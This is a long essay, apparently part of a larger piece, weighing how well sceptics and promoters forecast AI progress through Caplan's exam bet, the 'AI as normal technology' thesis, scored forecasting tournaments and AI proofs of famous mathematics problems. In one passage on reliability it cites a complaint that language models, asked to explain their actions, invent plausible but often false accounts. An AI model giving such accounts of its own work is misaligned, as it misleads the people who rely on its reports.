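The economist Bryan Caplan bet against AI doing well on his exams. He gave ChatGPT the autumn 2022 midterm from his labour economics course, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. In January 2023, he announced a $500 bet in *AI Bet!* with Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI. Barnett would win if, by 30 January 2029, an AI earned an A on at least five of Caplan's six latest midterms, with one attempt at each.

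Caplan's reasoning is close to the view that AI is another round of overpromising. He estimated that at least 95 per cent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he saw no good reason to exempt AI. "AI fandom looks more like a mass hysteria than a sensible reaction," he wrote. He also seems to have bet carefully, judging by the headline of The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023).

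Three months later, a reader gave GPT-4 the same midterm. It scored 73 out of 100, which was an A and equivalent to the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that he would have expected "a C this year, a B in three years" and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. Barnett marked the answers separately in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and also gave them an A, though not by a wide margin.

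Caplan first suspected that his published exam had got into GPT-4's training data. Friends assured him that it hadn't, but he checked anyway by giving GPT-4 the midterm from a new course with no earlier exams. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he reported that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the top score in the class.

He didn't concede, and still gave himself a 10 to 15 per cent chance of winning by luck. By February 2025 the chance was down to 7 per cent on the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. The bet can run until 2029.

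Some readers thought the exams mainly rewarded agreement with Caplan. A commenter on The Big Questions' *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023) called the second exam a test of "guessing the teacher's password". The marks partly support this. On the first exam, GPT-4 got full marks for reporting what two other economists had written, but only three out of ten on a basic question about supply and demand. On the second, however, it can't have earned many points by agreeing with Caplan. Its one perfect answer was a calculation, and its lowest mark came on a question about universal basic income, where its answer didn't reflect his low opinion of the idea.

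### Limits of a system and limits of a method

The argument from these episodes is that critics mistook the limits of current systems for limits of the method. A system may fail because its method can't do the task at any size, or because it is too small and has had too little training. To tell which, you have to see whether failures become rarer as systems grow, because a single failure is consistent with both.

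The critics gave too little weight to AI's progress. One reader of Caplan's blog complained about sceptics who say that AI can answer question A but not the harder question B, and forget that six months earlier it couldn't answer A. Another pointed out that anyone who always applies Caplan's 95 per cent rule will usually be right but will miss every technology that matters. Even people who followed AI closely underestimated its progress. One participant in the bet on longer timelines wrote on the prediction-market page that "my AI timelines were simply too long", and that extrapolating past trends would have shown that a loss was likely.

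Marcus and Davis theorized that the method would fail because a system trained on text learns about words and never about the world. But GPT-4 also learned mostly from text. If models of this kind now answer the questions, then either they learn more about the world from text than Marcus and Davis believed, or the questions require less knowledge of the world than Marcus and Davis believed. Either way, they were wrong to infer from their theory that bigger models would keep failing in the same way.

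Larger models also won't necessarily fix every failure. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *On being wrong about AI* that he was a sceptic until the evidence changed his mind during the pandemic. He still says it isn't clear where things are headed, while many of his colleagues are confident that language models will soon plateau.

The critics' mistakes also don't show that promoters' claims were justified. An AI company can exaggerate what its current system does even if critics underestimate the next one. But Marcus and Davis themselves described OpenAI's technical paper on GPT-3 as fairly reserved about whether GPT-3 was a step towards AGI.

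### How the critics can answer

Critics can reply that published questions may enter the training data, so a model that answers them may only be reproducing that data. This objection still applies to the six stories of 2020, which are useless as a test by 2026 because people have discussed them online for years. It explains the other episodes much less well, because the ImageNet organisers withheld the answers to the 2012 test, Lee Sedol chose his moves as he played, and Caplan wrote his second exam for a new course. The best evidence now comes from problems that nobody had solved, since a model could not have copied the answers. Todd notes that an AI system seems to have solved one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, although full acceptance may take years. In 2025 Marcus had dismissed former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's forecast of such progress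 as "pure fantasy".

Critics can also say that people remember these episodes because they were surprising. Hardly anyone mentions *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, in which the economist Steven Landsburg gave GPT-4 questions from his own final exams. It scored 4 out of 90, in the same month as it came top of Caplan's class. Enthusiasts also have a poor record. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the software engineer Dan Luu says that he reviewed futurists' predictions in 2022 and found them generally wrong in both their results and their reasoning.

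This reply is right, and it holds however much models improve. A handful of famous episodes can show that able specialists sometimes badly underestimated AI, but not how often they did so compared with the opposite mistake. The GPT-3 story has the further problem that Marcus and Davis kept only questions that a version of the system had already got wrong. Because its answers varied with the wording, some of those questions would probably have gone better on a second try even without a better model. Measuring how common underestimation was requires forecasts that people recorded before they knew the result. Todd's scorecard uses such forecasts, and it also shows that most people expected too little progress.

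Critics can also answer that they were talking about understanding and reliability, which a good test score doesn't settle. If "understanding" means something that no performance could demonstrate, the models of 2026 may lack it as much as GPT-3 did. But then its absence gives us no reason to predict that they will fail at any particular task. Marcus and Davis did make such predictions, and that part of their case has held up poorly.

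The objection about reliability has held up better. In *The Future of Everything Is Lies*, an April 2026 essay, aphyr complains that language models asked to explain their actions make up plausible accounts that are often nonsense. Todd reports that METR's time horizon for an 80 per cent success rate reached three hours that same month, so even the best system would fail about one in five software tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

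AI has come so far in mathematics partly because researchers can work around this weakness there. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a model can produce many wrong proofs as long as one is right. The checker follows exact rules, so pairing it with a model is roughly the combination of deep learning and symbols that Marcus recommended in 2022. Most work has no such checker. A lawyer who uses a model to draft a contract has to find the mistakes herself, so Marcus and Davis's warning that "you can never really trust what it says" still applies.

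## The case that capability and usefulness must be judged separately

A model that drafts contracts may be a remarkable technical achievement and still save very little time for the lawyer who checks them. Some people cite cases like this in support of a third view of AI, that the optimists have often correctly predicted what AI systems would be able to do but have often been wrong about the effects.

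Some optimists agree. Reason's *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True* (2026) quotes Altman as saying they had been roughly right about the technology but "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". He may have had commercial reasons for saying so. The economist David Autor suggested that the heads of AI companies had perhaps noticed the labour market changing more slowly than they expected, or realised that it's bad business to say your product will destroy the economy.

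Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast is better evidence because he published it in 2021, in a scenario called "What 2026 looks like". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that he has conceded this.

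### Why past victories don't settle the next dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known advocates of this position. They set out an early version of it in 2022, in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, in response to many researchers' belief that, because they have proved sceptics wrong before, they will do so again. These researchers expect to refute even those who say that deep learning can't predict who will commit a crime or do well in a job.

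Narayanan and Kapoor accept the history but reject the inference, because the obstacles have changed. Neural networks once lacked data and computing power, which engineers could supply. The remaining obstacles are "socio-technical", meaning they lie as much in how people and institutions work as in the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers overlook this because of several errors of extrapolation.

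It is a mistake to assume that because deep learning can label photographs, it needs only a new set of examples to do something else. A photograph of a cat contains everything you need to see that it's a cat, but a job application doesn't contain the illness or the bad manager that will determine how the applicant does next year. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore separate perception from judgement, and both from predicting what people will do. In a later note they pointed to research in which even the best methods for social prediction had low accuracy and did little or no better than simple statistical formulas.

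Researchers also neglect domain experts. Many share the view of Rich Sutton, an AI researcher who used the examples of chess, Go, computer vision and language processing to argue that building human knowledge into AI systems holds progress back. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a game has a clear goal, while a team of data scientists working on car finance struggled even to define what their program should predict. A lender might want to know who will miss a payment, who will never repay, or who will be profitable anyway, and someone who understands the business has to choose. Narayanan and Kapoor compare forecasts that AI will make professions obsolete to the inventor of the typewriter announcing the end of journalism.

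Critics complain that researchers declare a problem solved once a system scores well on a laboratory benchmark. That habit mattered little when the main uses of machine learning were placing advertisements and recommending products, because a bad recommendation does almost no harm. In medicine or driving, a single failure can be catastrophic. Engineers in other fields expect to spend five or ten years turning a successful prototype into a mass-market product.

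The remaining error is to assume that past trends will continue. Researchers had made a lot of progress by building bigger networks without changing the basic design, and some concluded that more hardware would be enough to reach AGI.

### What has aged badly

The warning about trends has held up worst, for the same reason as Marcus's essay about a wall. Narayanan and Kapoor repeated it in June 2024 in "AI scaling myths", which their own list of essays, *At a glance*, summarises as "Scaling will run out. The question is when." That prediction has no date, so it is very hard to disprove.

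Narayanan and Kapoor also said in 2022 that deep learning worked well in "a limited set of domains and tasks", and that Sutton's argument failed outside games and narrowly defined tasks in vision and language. Chatbots now write and translate on almost any subject, so general methods have succeeded in a much messier area than Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for.

Narayanan and Kapoor also dismissed the discussion of AGI as having "lost touch with reality", called the goal of aligning a supposedly imminent AGI with human interests "fanciful", and declined to argue the point. They may still turn out to be right that AGI wasn't imminent in 2022. But in July 2026, in a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference to take recursive self-improvement seriously. The idea that AI systems could build better AI systems, which would build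 better ones still, was part of the discussion he and Kapoor had dismissed.

### AI as normal technology

In their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they still expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They use "normal" broadly, to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. Interviewing Narayanan for *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk objected that something on the scale of electricity still feels rather abnormal.

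The thesis depends on dividing the path from laboratory to economy into stages. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives a simple example. Creating a new language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan splits diffusion in two and gives each stage its own measure and its own sources of delay:

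| Stage | What measures it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation in products | Studies of how much a tool helps professionals | Unreliability, and the last stretch of development |
| Early adoption | Surveys | Learning to use the tool, and safety |
| Adaptation | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms, and changing laws and norms |

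Invention can be slow because researchers follow fashion. The essay cites Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

DeepMind's AlphaZero program and driverless cars illustrate the second stage. Both improve by practising. AlphaZero could play itself at chess for a few hours and become better than any human, but driverless cars took over two decades because developers could let them practise on harder roads only when it was safe. Office work has a milder form of the same problem, since much of the knowledge in an organisation isn't written down and a system has to learn it on the job.

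Adoption is slow because people have to change their habits. A company can release a new feature to hundreds of millions of users overnight, but they may not use it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after ChatGPT got models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day.

Adaptation takes longest, and electricity is their main example. Factory owners gained little at first from installing electric motors. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits hardly appeared in the productivity statistics. The benefits came once owners had redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Even after an industry adapts, its gains may not reach its customers. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents twice as fast, they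 may file twice as many.

On this account, a benchmark measures the first stage and very little else. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at, more than the ability to practise it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this problem is systematic, because the tasks that are easiest to score are the least like a professional's real work.

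### Direction, speed and scale

In November 2026, Williams drew a related distinction when considering three claims: that AI systems will soon do most of the work of building better ones, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that such systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim predicts a direction, a speed and a scale, and you can accept the direction while doubting the rest.

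Williams calls this attitude "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible sceptics accept how fast capabilities have grown, and don't assume that human abilities rest on a mechanism that machines could never copy. They doubt the enthusiasts partly because a forecast of the largest and fastest change in history needs extraordinary evidence. Williams admits he knows of no decisive argument for this scepticism. In Mounk's interview *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, Williams says he expects a revolution at least as large as the industrial one, in much less time.

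The distinction matters for anyone who has to prepare. Suppose someone forecasts in 2026 that machines will do most office work by 2029, and it happens in 2041. The forecast would be wrong by twelve years, but a government that dismissed it as hype and did nothing would have made the worse mistake. Getting the direction right without giving a date is still only a modest achievement, but forecasters don't always manage it. Kokotajlo's social predictions mostly got the direction wrong.

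In the same month, the political writer Richard Hanania argued that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI "have clearly been correct", and that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. "Where is the growth? The job loss?" he asked. One of his critics replied that measures of capability such as METR's are rising exponentially and that extrapolating them suggests very short timelines. In a second post, Hanania answered that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer to look at market indicators.

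This is a good argument against anyone who promised an economic upheaval by 2026, but a much weaker one against longer forecasts. The growth from electricity was still missing in 1900, and it came later. People who expect upheaval only after AI has automated AI research wouldn't expect to see much of it yet either. The missing growth shows that the capabilities of 2026 haven't been enough so far, but we can't tell from it whether the gap will last five years or forty.

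### Could the thesis turn out to be wrong?

If rapid gains in capability and a barely changing economy both count in the thesis's favour, one may wonder what would count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor add to this doubt in their guide, where they concede that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological" and call it "a very weak claim". They also say that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. They give no probabilities, and "decades" is too vague for them to be proved wrong by any particular date.

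In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reason that fast calculation helps in chess, but much of what decides an election is unpredictable, and good human forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be forecast.

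Both predictions have loopholes. The human forecasters may use simple automated tools, and the guide adds that advances in AI will often also improve people's performance, so the humans could keep up by relying on more and more AI. On persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor discount an experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. By that standard, an AI system that raised more money than professional fundraisers wouldn't refute them, so they need to say what result would.

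They gave one dated forecast, almost in passing. When Kokotajlo and others, who wrote the imminent-superintelligence scenario "AI 2027", asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much as it did in 2025. In late 2026 that seemed about right for the economy but less so for mathematics. Williams reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

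The stages also imply a testable prediction: change should come soonest where mistakes do little harm and the work is already on a computer, and latest where mistakes do serious harm and the rules are strict. So far this fits what Narayanan told his July audience, that software engineers and AI researchers were the first to face the question of how to adapt. The thesis can explain a delay in almost any single industry, but it would be hard to defend if change came equally fast in all of them, with hospitals and courts handing over their most serious decisions as quickly as programmers handed over their code.

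### If AI does the adapting

The most serious objection to the thesis is that AI systems might take over the inventing, installing and reorganising that people had to do in every historical example. Electrification took decades partly because owners had to learn by trial and error how to design an electric factory. A sufficiently capable system could plan the new layout, write the software and teach the staff. New firms could also start with AI systems in place of whole departments, and so have no old habits to change.

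The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will cover the full range of human abilities, including managing other AIs. He thinks no task is necessarily out of AI's reach, since a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar case to economists at an IMF meeting in October 2026. He writes in *Import AI 477* that he told them to expect significant, rapid change because AI was beginning to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously.

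Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system can't remove external limits by improving its own design. Somebody still has to test a new drug on patients, however quickly a machine designed it, and societies won't let AI systems experiment on people as fast as the systems can produce ideas. American air traffic control runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious, so a shortage of intelligence doesn't seem to be holding it back.

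Some researchers also doubt that automating research would change the models themselves as much as people expect. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks AI systems will be superhuman at engineering large computing clusters within a few years. He expects this to make experiments far easier without making the models dramatically different in nature.

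The reply about outside limits is convincing for medicine and air traffic control, but less so for work that takes place entirely on computers and that a machine can check easily, which includes a good deal of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. Fourteen months later, Williams cited an assessment by METR that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI itself. That is compatible with the gradual automation of research that Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted, but "nowhere close" now looks too confident.

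Their reply is partly a recommendation. They write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems, but a company that fears its competitors may remove such limits whether or not it should. The 2025 guide claimed that the framework would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves. Narayanan was more cautious in his 2026 keynote, where he said that it holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. He still denies that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

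## What scored forecasts show

Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities, but other people have made dated, numerical predictions about AI, sometimes for prize money. Enough of those dates have passed to show that forecasters mostly underestimated AI on test scores and mathematics, while their record on other questions is mixed.

### Contest problems and exam questions

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Professional forecasters on the site Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of problems from competitions for strong high-school students, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level.

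The best system scored 6.9 per cent on MATH when the contest opened. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3 per cent. They had thought any score above 20 per cent extremely unlikely, according to a review of forecasts from these years on the blog Planned Obsolescence. On MMLU they expected 57 per cent, and the best model reached 68. On the other two benchmarks, AI improved somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in video and somewhat more slowly at resisting images altered to fool it.

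The forecasters were unlucky with the date, but that doesn't excuse their confidence. On the day the forecast fell due, a Google model called Minerva raised the record on MATH from about 7 per cent to 50.3. If the forecast had been due a day earlier, their 12.7 per cent would have looked too high. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI would by then have passed the score it in fact reached in 2022.

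The next round went better, which suggests that some forecasters had learned from the earlier miss. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th, where the 50th would match his median forecast exactly. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well as he did, but Hypermind's forecasters again gave almost no chance to the actual MMLU score.

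### Mathematics and hydrogen

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in the questions' subjects, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known.

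Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. It happened in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. Across all four questions, superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

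The same people expected too much of green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So the low forecasts for AI didn't come from general pessimism about technology.

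The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, which suggests that the experts were more optimistic about technology in general and had no special insight. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

### What a single surprise is worth

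A common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For the Olympiad gold:

- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95
- Experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84

Both are terrible. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

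The gold medal was 3.7 times as probable if the experts' figure was right as it was if the superforecasters' was (8.6 / 2.3 ≈ 3.7, the likelihood ratio). Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right would now put about 79 per cent on the experts' figure.

That is still weak evidence about either group's skill. Events correctly given an 8.6 per cent chance still happen about one time in twelve. If AI had missed the medal, the scores would have been about 0.0005 and 0.007, both excellent, and we would have learned almost nothing about which group was better. Telling a bad forecaster from an unlucky one requires many fairly independent events. The other three AI benchmarks in the tournament add less evidence than they seem to, because the same improvement in language models raised all four results.

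The AI systems also had some luck with the exam. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, to argue that the 2025 exam had only one hard problem, which was exceptionally hard. The systems failed on that problem but solved the other five, just enough for gold. Earlier models could already solve problems about as hard as those five. The systems might have missed gold on a more typical exam, so the result is a poor measure of how far the technology had come by July 2025. It does show that the 2022 forecasters gave too low a probability to AI reaching even that level.

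### Benchmarks compared with everything else

The forecasts discussed so far were mostly about test scores. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned a tournament from Metaculus with a wider range of questions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved. Taken together, the results gave no sign that forecasters tended to overestimate or underestimate AI progress.

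Prieto split the questions by subject and found that the forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts, such as those for the stock-market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but chance could explain the error.

Prieto warns against relying on these results to conclude that AI does better on tests than in the world, since some of the other measures have little to do with AI progress. The computing questions were partly about a ranking of the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers in a given half-year may depend mainly on when conferences set their deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Even so, anyone who generalises from benchmarks to all forecasts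 about AI has to explain why these forecasters weren't too cautious on average.

### What enthusiasts expected of 2025

The forecasters in a survey by AI Digest were much keener on AI. The site recruited 421 people through social media and its newsletter to predict the end of 2025, and half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

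| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics, 2025 problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
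| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, which raised the starting figures to 71.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 24 per cent on FrontierMath. Some forecasters therefore knew that AI had just made a large jump.

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with one clear underestimate (Cybench) and one mild overestimate (SWE-bench Verified). People who expected human-level machines before 2030 did no better than the rest. Underestimation wasn't inevitable, since a group that followed the field closely and assumed fast progress was fairly accurate one year ahead.

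The forecasters did worse on revenue and public opinion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, $6.4 billion, most forecasts would have been much too low, because revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year. This is the strongest evidence in the table against the view that AI impresses in tests but disappoints customers, although revenue measures what customers pay, not what they gain. The forecasters also expected about three times as much public concern as there was.

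### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has polled experts, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its founding paper, finds that the vast majority of their forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders predict.

Several of these forecasts were out of date within months. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33 per cent on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, matching the 2030 forecast. But a reader commented below the article that this set had only 15 hard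 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together solved three. Todd gives a higher figure for LiveCodeBench Pro, 53 per cent by the end of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, so the two scores probably come from different sets.

Todd, who was on the panel, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored about 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. A June 2026 revision of FrontierMath corrected faulty problems, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable, but no plausible correction explains a difference that large.

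In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of the year, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

The panel's members have slightly raised their forecasts of AI's importance. On a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 is a technology of the century, superforecasters' average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert still expects it in 2050, under a demanding definition.

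### Unsolved mathematics

The largest forecasting error was about mathematical research. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. According to Todd's summary, the median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054.

The researchers who answered may not be typical. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the survey, explains that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. Employees of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. The same respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave 2098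 for the automation of every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would have made the forecast too early.

A median of 2054 also allows for earlier dates, so one proof in 2026 doesn't refute the forecast. But there was more than one, and other specialists were just as surprised. In February 2026, Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, called mathematics "quite 'safe'" from AI. He said in The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) that he hadn't seen a plausible case of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and in October OpenAI released about 700 results at once. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions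 to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results "complete science fiction".

Of these results, the one others have confirmed most thoroughly is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported a day later that dozens of people had compiled the code, that several independent programs had accepted the proof, and that the statement it proves is the one specialists had already vetted. The last check matters because a computer would also accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

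No human yet understands the whole argument. In the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), Alpöge says he chose the approach and Claude then "far outpaced" him. He admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99 per cent certain the proof was correct.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, is less firmly established. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a written proof and a Lean version in September. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the code doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, in which case OpenAI's system may have found two proofs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster published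 a stronger result in November, but their proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

OpenAI has solved only half of a third problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied an OpenAI model had proved the theory mathematically sound. The other half, known as the mass gap, is untouched. OpenAI hadn't released the 1,147-page written proof at the time.

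None of this has won a prize. The rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and a two-year wait, as Port explains in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but defended the institute's "unhurried" evaluation.

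In LEAP (2025), the median forecast among 277 experts was a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or "substantially assist" in solving one, by 2040. The Riemann proof seems to meet that wording fourteen years early. Todd had given 7 per cent by the end of 2027. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, superforecasters still gave only a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would fall before the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

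Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires a system that works independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, and they could still be right under the question's exact terms. Low forecasts can be correct too. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, the crowd gave a 1 per cent chance of a solution before July 2025, and none came.

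### Scoring the promoters

The people in these tournaments had little to gain from a bold forecast. Hype is supposed to come from people with more to gain, such as chief executives, but there are no forecasting tournaments for them, so the record of their forecasts is less complete.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He missed both dates. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, fourteen months after the forecast. The count is Anthropic's own, and the company has strong reasons to use its own product, so other employers were presumably further behind. It also measures lines of code, and someone still has to decide what to build and check that it works. But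 anyone who prepared in 2025 for AI to write most of a leading laboratory's code by mid-2026 would have been right to do so.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors did better with AI 2027. Todd cites their own estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, so what they expected to take a year takes between 13 and 17 months. Some delay was to be expected, because the scenario described the course of events they considered most likely, and their median dates were later. They underestimated revenue. AI 2027 projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

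Eric Schmidt's forecast of AI's progress in mathematics came true about as fast as he said. Marcus called it "pure fantasy" without giving a probability. If we generously read that as a 5 per cent chance, his Brier score is about 0.90. Schmidt deserves credit for this forecast, but judging him as a forecaster would require scoring his others too, because someone who makes enough bold predictions will get some right.

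Todd concludes that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. Amodei's forecast falls outside even that range if applied to the whole software industry, and promoters have missed by much more over longer periods, as Geoffrey Hinton did with radiologists. Todd also looked at only 18 months, when AI was improving unusually fast. Still, if advances take up to three times as long as promised, the exaggeration is modest compared with Simon and Newell's chess forecast, which was thirty years late. On recent AI capabilities, promoters' forecasts were more accurate than those of most independent experts.

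### Why the forecasts ran low

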